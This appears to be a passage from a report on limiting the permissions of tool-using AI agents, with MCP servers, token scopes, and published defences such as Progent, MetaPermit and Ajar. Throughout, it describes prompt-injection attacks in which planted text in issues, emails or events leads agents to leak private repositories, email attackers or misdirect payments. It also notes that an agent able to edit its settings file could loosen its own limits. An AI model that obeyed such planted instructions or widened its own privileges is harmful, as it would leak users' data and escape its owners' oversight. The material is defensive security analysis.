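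Permissions also accumulate. When a client requests an extra scope, it should include all the scopes it requested before, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. An agent that needed `files:write` once therefore keeps it in later tokens. The specification's steps for adding scopes don't include one for removing them, so the organisation has to remove them through expiry or review.

### Settings in official servers

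GitHub's server has several settings that limit what an agent can do. By default, according to GitHub, it enables the tool groups for repositories, issues and pull requests. The settings below come from GitHub's documentation, including its *Server Configuration Guide*.

| Setting | What it does | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tool groups | Loads only the chosen groups, such as `issues` | Reading and writing with every tool in the group |
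| Single tools | Loads only the named tools | Using them on any repository the token covers |
| Excluded tools | Removes the named tools | Using new tools that GitHub adds later |
| Read-only mode | Removes every tool that writes, even if the user has named it | Reading private repositories |
| Lockdown mode | Withholds text in public repositories by people who can't change the repository's files | Reading planted text that a colleague has copied in |

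Enabling tools individually instead of by group can greatly reduce the number an agent can use. In an example from GitHub (2025), a user needs only two tools, one for reading files and one for reading pull requests, but loading the two groups they belong to would enable 27. GitHub promotes this setting mainly as a way to save space in the model's context, so a user may narrow an agent's permissions for that reason alone.

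About 17% of users turn on read-only mode for GitHub's server, according to Model Context Protocol. This mode prevents an agent from changing anything through that server, but an agent that also has an email server can still read a private file and send it to someone. The code editor VS Code also skips its confirmation prompts for read-only tools, as GitHub points out, so the user may not notice that the agent has opened a private repository.

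GitHub's server also removes hidden text, such as invisible characters, from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. An attacker can get around this by writing malicious instructions in visible text.

Users can keep these settings in a file inside their project. An agent that can edit the file might be able to loosen its own limits, which is one reason the agencies advise organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges.

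Anthropic's filesystem server has a different kind of setting, a list of folders the agent may use. Because of flaws like those Beber found, this list works best with a second check outside the server, such as a restricted operating-system account.

### A policy for answering public issues

Suppose the small firm wants its agent to answer issues in the public repository and do nothing else. For the invented code-hosting server, with its read, comment and delete tools, a suitable policy would be:

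| Part | Rule | Who or what enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has its own account, with the head of development as its owner | The code-hosting service |
| Token | It can read files and issues and write comments, in the public repository only | The code-hosting service |
| Tools | The agent can use the read and comment tools, but not the delete tool or any new tool | The host |
| Arguments | The repository in each call must be the public one | The host or a gateway |
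| Other servers | The agent has none | The host |
| Connections | The agent's machine can contact only the model provider and the code-hosting service | A firewall |
| Approval | A person approves each comment for the first two weeks | The host |
| Expiry | The token stops working after 30 days | The code-hosting service |

If the company issuing the tokens offers only ones that cover a whole account, the firm using the agent can still limit it to the public repository by giving the agent's account access to only that repository.

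The limit on arguments is useful even when the token covers only one repository. Any GitHub token can read files from any public repository, so a planted instruction could make the agent fetch more instructions from a stranger's repository. A rule that fixes the repository's name prevents this.

To test the policy, a tester uses the agent's token to request a private file and to comment on a private issue. Both requests must fail. Deletion should be tested on a trial repository, using a second token with the same permissions there, because a failed test on the real repository would delete it. The tester should also confirm that the agent's token stops working after it expires.

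This policy prevents the agent from leaking the private repositories, the danger that led to the high risk rating. A stranger could still trick the agent into posting bad advice or an insult in the firm's name.

On GitHub's own server, the closest tools are `issue_read` and `add_issue_comment`. According to GitHub, both require the same broad scope, `repo`, so a classic token with that scope lets the agent comment on issues as well as read them. A fine-grained token for the one repository fits better. Lockdown mode would not suit this case because it returns an error when the agent tries to read an issue from an outsider, and those are the issues the firm wants answered.

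Read-only mode would suit a more cautious firm. The agent would draft each answer, and an employee would post it.

### How permissions become too wide

Permissions often grow because an agent's task grows. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because it only has to find problems. Later the team wants the agent to fix them, which requires write access. The team grants broader permissions than the agent needs instead of designing a new role, and rarely reviews them.

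The agencies' procurement scenario shows how permissions can become more dangerous even if no one expands them. An organisation has an agent handle purchase approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's results and trust its actions.

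An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker gains the agent's access through that tool, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent performed each action. The agent is another confused deputy, and the damage includes whatever the other agents do based on its results.

A review that looked only for new permissions would have found none, because the agent still had its original access. The reviewer also has to ask what now depends on the agent and which tools it has gained. Microsoft recommends requiring a new approval whenever the agent's work changes significantly. It also recommends examining an agent's permissions together, since roles that are reasonable separately can be dangerous in combination.

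The organisation could have split the procurement agent's work between two agents, one that read suppliers' messages but had no access to payments, and another that prepared payments but couldn't read outside mail. The agencies recommend this kind of separation, with an expiry date on any authority one agent passes to another. The payment agent would still have to check the details it received, because the first agent could pass on an attacker's false invoice.

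### Vetting the tool, then authorising each call

A token's permissions don't depend on what the agent has just read. If a token allows both reading private files and posting public comments, the service will accept a public comment even when the agent has just opened a private file. Ravindran and Deochake's *ToolGuardian* (July 2026) describes a system that takes earlier calls into account.

ToolGuardian vets a tool before an agent can use it. It collects up to four kinds of evidence: the tool's description, its system calls, its effects in a trial run with imitation services, and its source code. It turns this evidence into facts such as "this tool can run commands" or "this tool contacted an address not in its description". Written rules then determine whether to reject the tool or admit it with restrictions, with a warning or freely. For example, one rule rejects any tool that can both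 run commands and use the network.

After admitting a tool, ToolGuardian checks each call against a profile of the current task. It blocks the call if the task doesn't permit the tool's abilities or effects, if the tool's behaviour doesn't match its description, or if the call would be dangerous after an earlier one. In one case, an agent has a tool that reads a database and another that updates projects on GitHub. Both tools are harmless and pass the vetting. But when the agent reads database records and then tries to update a project, ToolGuardian blocks the update because the records could leave the organisation.

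Ravindran and Deochake tested the vetting on eight harmless tools and eight malicious versions of real tools.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Harmless tools restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Description and system calls | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| The same, plus trial runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| The same, plus source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

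Access to source code helped ToolGuardian catch one more malicious tool but also led it to reject two harmless ones. One of these controls a terminal, and its code can run programs and capture the screen, which is dangerous but necessary for its job. ToolGuardian admitted no harmless tool without restrictions at any level of evidence.

Ravindran and Deochake wrote 20 scenarios to test ToolGuardian's checks on individual calls, and it judged all of them correctly. They developed the scenarios alongside the rules, so this mainly shows that the rules work as intended. They also wrote the same policy as ordinary program code and as instructions for a language model, and both versions also got all 20 right.

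With the policy's rules about combinations removed, the program-code version still judged every single-call scenario correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step scenarios. Without explicit rules, the language model wrongly allowed one dangerous scenario and blocked four harmless ones. The published scores imply that only six of the 20 scenarios were harmless, so it blocked most of them.

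If the code-hosting firm's agent needed both private and public repositories, ToolGuardian could protect the firm with a rule that blocks public comments once the agent has read a private file. But someone has to write the rule and the task profile, and a mistake in either would lead to wrong decisions every time. For a company's remote server, ToolGuardian also couldn't inspect the source code or system calls, so it would have to rely on the description and trial runs.

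### Asking the user each time

The remaining option is to require a person's approval before the agent acts. The MCP specification recommends asking the user to confirm sensitive operations and showing them the tool's inputs, so that they can notice private data before it is sent.

Approval works best when requests are rare and the user can see and understand the whole action. A request to delete a named repository meets these conditions. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the user couldn't see the whole action because most of the outgoing message was outside the visible part of the window. Aider's request to fetch a web page was hard to understand, since few users would recognise an internal address. As of March 2026, according to Model Context Protocol, no MCP client showed a tool's annotations in its approval prompts, so users didn't see whether the developer had marked a tool as destructive.

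Frequent approval requests can cause approval fatigue, in which people accept out of habit. Suppose the firm's agent answers 40 issues a day and makes four calls for each, three to read and one to comment. Requiring a person to approve every call produces 160 requests a day, or 3,200 in a month of 20 working days. If one of those calls results from an attack, the person has to spot it among 3,199 harmless ones. Requiring approval only for comments reduces the total to 800 a month, and each request then shows text that the public will see.

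The evidence on how often users simply accept confirmation prompts is weak. Invariant Labs suspected that many users choose "always allow" but didn't measure it. Model Context Protocol reports that developers of autonomous agents regard the prompts as friction and rely on sandboxing instead, but it gives no acceptance rate.

The agencies recommend human approval for high-stakes actions and approval by several agents for moderate-stakes ones. Agent approval would save people time, but the same planted text could mislead all the agents if they run on the same model.

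Narrow permissions also make approval easier. If the agent's token covers only the public repository, the person approving a comment just has to judge whether it is correct and polite. They don't have to recognise sentences from private files, as they would if the token covered all 41 repositories.

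## How much damage do minimum permissions prevent, and what do they cost?

### Counting the blast radius

A simple way to measure a blast radius is to count pairs, each made up of an operation and a resource on which an attacker could perform it. The small firm's blanket token allows three operations (reading, commenting and deleting) on 41 repositories:

3 operations × 41 repositories = 123 pairs

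The narrow policy for answering public issues allows reading and commenting on one repository, which is 2 pairs.

Now suppose the agent also has to read one private repository to answer questions about a coming release. This adds one pair to the policy, for a total of 3, but a planted issue can again lead the agent to leak private text in a public comment.

| Permissions | Pairs | Private repositories the agent could leak |
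|---|---|---|
| Blanket token | 123 | 40 |
| Answering public issues | 2 | 0 |
| The same, plus reading one private repository | 3 | 1 |

Counting pairs also ignores how much damage each one could allow. Suppose the repository the agent now needs holds customer records, and leaking them would cost the firm $200,000. The other 39 private repositories hold old website templates, and leaking them would cost $100 per repository. An attacker could cause $203,900 of damage through leaks with the blanket token, and $200,000 with the three-pair policy. The policy removes 120 of the 123 pairs but only about 2% of the possible loss from leaks.

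### Limits on tools, arguments and order

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) compares several kinds of limit using the same tasks from AgentDojo. In this 2024 benchmark, an agent handles 97 office, chat, travel and banking requests in simulated accounts while an attacker plants instructions in what the agent reads.

Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and the list of available tools, and writes a plan. The plan lists the tools the task needs, fixes any arguments the request determines (such as a recipient), and specifies which steps must come first. Ordinary code then checks every call against the plan. In one task, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event, and the event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker. The plan includes only calendar and contact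 lookups, so the code blocks the email.

The table shows results for 76 tasks that Shavit kept separate from those used to develop the system. The system blocks calls to tools that are outside the plan or out of order, and flags calls with wrong arguments for review. The "flagged" column includes blocks.

| Limits | Attacks that succeed | Normal tasks flagged | Normal tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
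| None | 45.7% | – | – |
| Tools | 9.6% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Tools and arguments | 4.3% | 32.9% | 16.2% |
| Tools and order | 7.3% | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 40.4% | 31.1% |
| Tools and arguments, with free lookups | 4.3% | 25.4% | 8.8% |

A plain list of allowed tools provides most of the protection. Adding limits on the order of tool calls to the other two limits is a poor trade-off, because it stops about two more attacks in a hundred but nearly doubles the share of normal tasks blocked.

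In the last row, the agent can read the user's own mail, files and calendar without a check. Shavit reasons that reading does no harm until the agent sends or changes something, and those later calls are still checked. But fetching a web page can do harm on its own, because the address can carry private data to an attacker. When Shavit also exempted web pages from checks in the strictest version, attack success rose from 2.0% to 5.8%. The reasoning also fails for the firm's changed task, because the plan has to allow the later call, a public comment.

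All the attack figures are estimates. Shavit took recorded runs of a GPT-4o model from May 2024 and worked out which calls the code would have stopped, rather than running an agent under these limits. This overstates the protection, because a real agent might find another way to carry out the attack after a refusal. It probably also overstates how often the limits stop an agent from finishing the user's task, since the agent might find another way to do that too. In a small live trial with the newer GPT-5.2, the planted text reached the agent in all 20 runs and the agent never obeyed it, so the limits had nothing to prevent. But attacks in tool results worked on another newer model, GPT-5.5, almost half the time in the trials by Birhan and colleagues.

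AgentDojo's tool filter, which closely resembles the plain list, has been tested in live runs. A model picks the tools for a task and removes the rest. From the published logs for the same GPT-4o model, Shavit calculates that attacks succeeded in 6.5% of runs with the filter, and that the filter did not reduce the share of normal tasks the agent completed, which was 69.7% with it and 67.1% without it.

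Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, found a substantial cost when they tested the filter with a later version of GPT-4o. Average attack success fell from 44% to 9%, but the share of normal tasks completed also fell, from 84% to 71%. (Their text gives 58.84% for attacks without a defence, but that is the average task completion under attack, and their table supports the lower figure.)

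AgentSandbox, an early design, limited data as well as tools. A permanent agent kept the user's profile and created a temporary agent for each task, giving it only the data the task needed. For example, a temporary agent booking a flight would not receive the user's social security number, so it could not leak it. Attack success fell to 4.3%, and the agent still completed 82% of normal tasks. AgentSandbox also filtered messages in both directions, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from limiting data.

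### Policies that adapt to the task

A plan written at the start can't cover everything. Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's latest email says. The agent needs only a mail search at first, but Alice might have asked for a summary on Slack.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model revise the permission policy as the agent learns more. A separate program checks whether each revision narrows or widens the permissions. Narrower permissions take effect immediately, while wider ones need approval. With GPT-4o, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

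Those figures come from runs where every wider permission was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of revisions needed approval, so this review would take little of a user's time on similar tasks.

*MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fixed rules for every task. Before each tool call, a language model answers five multiple-choice questions, such as whether the tool serves the user's goal and whether the request justifies the call's arguments. The rules turn these answers into a decision. If a user asks for a refund to Bob, and a note in the transaction list says to pay Eve, the model should answer that nothing in the request justifies Eve's account number. The rules then block the payment, and MetaPermit returns the reason to the agent so it can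 retry with Bob's account number.

Ma and colleagues tested this with five types of attack on seven groups of tasks. The table shows the results for the model Qwen3-235B. No attack succeeded with MetaPermit in place.

| Tasks | Attacks that succeed without MetaPermit | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 11.3% | 65.2% | 77.1% |
| Slack | 48.8% | 67.4% | 50.1% |
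| Travel | 26.7% | 54.4% | 69.6% |
| Banking | 36.4% | 70.6% | 65.0% |
| Shopping | 27.7% | 45.1% | 9.3% |
| Daily life | 47.1% | 61.0% | 14.8% |
| GitHub | 28.8% | 69.1% | 19.2% |

In the first four groups, which come from AgentDojo, the gains and losses roughly balance. Performance improved on office and travel tasks, probably because the planted instructions no longer misled the agent. The last three groups contain longer, more open-ended tasks, in which text from outsiders may include instructions that the agent should follow. The agent lost most of its usefulness on these tasks. Many official tools, including GitHub's, serve this kind of work.

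These completion rates come from runs that contained an attack, and an agent without MetaPermit sometimes completed both the user's task and the attacker's. If those runs count as failures, the agent succeeded in 50.9% of cases without MetaPermit and 50.1% with it. This comparison is fair for an agent under constant attack. But most ordinary requests involve no attack, and when MetaPermit blocks one of those, the user loses the task without any gain in security.

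MetaPermit's decisions can also vary. When Ma and colleagues repeated 50 decisions 20 times each using another model, MiniMax-M2.7, MetaPermit gave the same answer all 20 times for only 42% of them. A request that worked earlier could therefore fail when a user repeats it.

### Attacks that the agent never tried

Permissions can be too wide even when few attacks succeed, because the agent may simply ignore an attack. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested defences without running an agent on the attacks. It gave each defence thousands of possible calls and recorded which ones the defence would allow.

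In one AgentDojo task, a landlord's notice raises the rent, and the agent has to change a standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. Sharma and colleagues also tested each defence on calls the task didn't need, such as redirecting a different standing order to an attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a list of allowed tools permits either both or neither.

They weighted the unneeded calls by harm. A reversible read or draft counts 1, a reversible action affecting someone else 3, an irreversible action within the user's own account 9, and an irreversible action that affects someone else or moves money 27. The resulting score is:

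leakage = weight of the unneeded calls allowed ÷ weight of all unneeded calls

The table gives the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the defences' decisions. An attack counts as open if the defence would allow every call the attack needs.

| Defence | Leakage | Attacks left open | Normal tasks completed, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of tool names | 35.5% | 99 of 609 | Not measured |
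| List of exact calls | 0.2% | 1 of 609 | Not measured |
| Permission Assistant, which judges each call against the request | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6%, 74.2% |
| CaMeL, which tracks where data came from | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6%, 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6%, 87.6% |
| AC4A, which sets a policy once per task | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6%, 50.5% |
| Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4%, 89.0% |

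Sharma and colleagues wrote the list of exact calls from the benchmark's own solutions. Real requests don't come with solutions, so nobody could write such a list for them in advance. The list shows how much the other defences could improve.

Progent and AC4A left similar amounts of unneeded permission open, but Progent didn't reduce task completion, while AC4A reduced it by 35 percentage points. The amount of work lost to narrow permissions therefore varies, and much depends on how well the policy fits the task.

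Weighting calls by harm is better than counting them equally, but it shares the weakness of risk scores that rate tools one at a time. Reading an unneeded private file has a weight of only 1.

### Why the results can't be ranked across studies

When Progent's developers, Shi and colleagues, tested it, 1.0% of attacks succeeded with Progent in place. Sharma and colleagues found that it left 34 of 609 attacks open, or 5.6%. These figures can both be correct because Shi and colleagues counted attacks that an agent completed, while Sharma and colleagues counted attacks that Progent would have allowed if an agent had tried them.

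CaMeL completed 65% of tasks in the Ajar tests but only 26% when Ma and colleagues ran it with MiniMax-M2.7. The two sets of tests used different models, and Ma and colleagues' also included attacks and the three open-ended groups, in which CaMeL completed no tasks. Shavit's figures come from recordings, so they shouldn't be ranked with either result.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) identifies a lack of agreed criteria as a problem for the whole field. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as the attacks prevented.

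### A misled agent and a compromised server

In all these experiments, the attacker misleads the agent, but the tools work properly. Shavit trusts the tool catalogue, and Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change a tool's code. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) promise protection only for services that follow their specifications.

Lists of tools, argument checks and approval prompts control the calls that an agent sends to the server, so they don't stop an attacker who has taken over the server itself. The server already holds the user's token, and the attacker can use it without waiting for a call, restricted only by the token's own limits.

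For the firm's original task, the blast radius depends on where the firm sets its limits:

| Where the firm sets the limits | Pairs open to a misled agent | Pairs open to a compromised server |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 123 | 123 |
| In the host only | 2 | 123 |
| In the token | 2 | 2 |

If 1,000 similar firms use the same remote server, an attacker who takes it over could reach 123,000 pairs through blanket tokens, or 2,000 through narrow ones.

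A narrow token limits the damage only if the service holding the data checks it independently of the MCP server. When a company gives its server direct access to its databases, an attacker who controls the server may be able to bypass the token. Asana's customers, for example, could not have prevented the exposure of their data by choosing narrower permissions, because the server failed to keep different customers' data separate.

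Users may also have no simple way to narrow a token. Of the live remote servers that Zhou and colleagues found, about 30% used OAuth, which can show the user named scopes to approve. Another 29% used fixed tokens or keys, which users can narrow only as far as the issuer allows.

Noyan argues in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however cleverly an attacker manipulates it. Likewise, the firm's code-hosting server can't open the 40 private repositories if nobody has given it a token that covers them.

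### Tasks with no single minimum

One objection to least privilege is that open-ended tasks, such as "sort out the project before Friday", have no fixed minimum set of permissions that anyone could list in advance.

Even a precisely defined task can have more than one minimum. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. To read a project's details in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can use either of two scopes:

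| Scope | Operations allowed | Operations that change something | Services covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

The first scope is narrower, but the second allows fewer changes. Each allows operations that the other doesn't, so neither is strictly smaller. Xu found such ties in about 30% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and in 3.2% of tasks for Google. Xu generated these tasks from the tables, and real agents' tasks may differ.

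Minimal permissions for the same task can differ greatly in scope. An agent can edit a message in Microsoft Teams with a permission that covers 6 operations or one that covers 265. Xu asked six leading models to choose among permissions that were sufficient for a task, and they picked a minimal one 99% of the time. But in 22% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. Xu therefore recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the request, because that person has to decide whether broad read access or the ability to make changes is more dangerous.

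Several permissions can all be much narrower than a blanket token, so the lack of a single minimum is a weak argument for using one that broad. An agent can also start with few permissions and add more as it works. In Xu's simulated jobs, each within one Google service, choosing the narrowest permission at every step led to the minimum for the whole job about 99% of the time.

Real connectors often have more permissions than they need. Zhu and colleagues built a program, MiniScope, that calculates the smallest set of scopes an agent's plan requires, and used it to identify six connectors with excess permissions. It is harder to say how common this is among MCP servers. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) reports that 1,438 of 2,562 MCP applications used network functions and 613 used risky file functions. Many of them may have needed these functions.

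Sometimes the service doesn't offer a narrow enough scope. *OAuthHub* (2026) describes a program on the user's device that filters data before an app receives it. For example, it can pass on a user's email address and language but withhold the rest of the profile. The same filtering could reduce what an agent sees.

### Work that narrow permissions break

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a policy allows each necessary call with probability p, and a task needs n calls, the chance that the policy allows all of them is:

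pⁿ

If each call that a task needs has a 95% chance of being allowed, the errors are independent, and the agent can't work around a refusal, a task with three calls gets through 86% of the time, but one with 20 calls only 36% of the time. This may partly explain why MetaPermit did so much worse on long tasks.

Refusals also lead people to grant broader permissions. Zhu and colleagues note that people who configure permissions by hand often grant too many for convenience. MiniScope instead prompts the user when a task needs a new scope, as a phone does when an app first requests camera access. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. At the upper end, approval fatigue would be a serious concern. The added delay was only 1% to 7%.

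A second check can recover some of the lost work. Shavit sent flagged calls to a reasoning model, along with the request, the plan and the earlier calls, but none of the text that tools had returned. With limits on tools and arguments and unrestricted lookups, the model allowed 7 of 28 harmless calls and none of 226 harmful ones. This reduced the share of normal tasks with a flag from 27.6% to 21.1%. Shavit didn't test attacks designed to deceive the reasoning model.

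Minimum permissions should have much smaller drawbacks for a narrow, repetitive job such as answering public issues. The agent makes the same few kinds of call each time, so the firm can test the policy on past issues and correct it before relying on it. If the firm used separate agents for routine and open-ended work, it could keep most of its permissions narrow.

### Harm within the permissions

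An attacker can also do harm using only what the policy allows. Zhu and colleagues exclude such attacks from MiniScope's guarantee. If an email tells the agent to delete a message and the agent has permission only to read, MiniScope prompts the user before allowing the deletion. If the user has already granted full access to the mailbox, MiniScope allows the deletion without a prompt.

Limits on arguments reduce this kind of harm, but many agents don't have them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports that the agent frameworks it examined control which tools are available but don't, by default, authorise each call. A developer who relies on these defaults gets protection similar to the list of tool names in the Ajar tests, which left 99 of 609 attacks possible.

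Many arguments also can't be fixed in advance. In Shavit's plans, 61% of the steps left the arguments open because the user's request didn't determine them. The firm can fix which repository its agent comments in, but not the wording of its answers to future questions.

Some attacks can cause harm without a forbidden tool call. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't stop attacks that change only what the agent tells the user. For example, planted text could lead an agent to describe a dangerous code change as safe, and an employee with wider permissions might then approve it.

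In the firm's changed task, the agent needs to read the private repository and comment in public, so cutting its permissions further can't prevent the leak without stopping the work. The firm can require human approval, set rules on combinations of calls, or change the task. If an employee copies the few facts about the coming release into the public repository, the agent no longer needs the third pair and can't leak the customer records.
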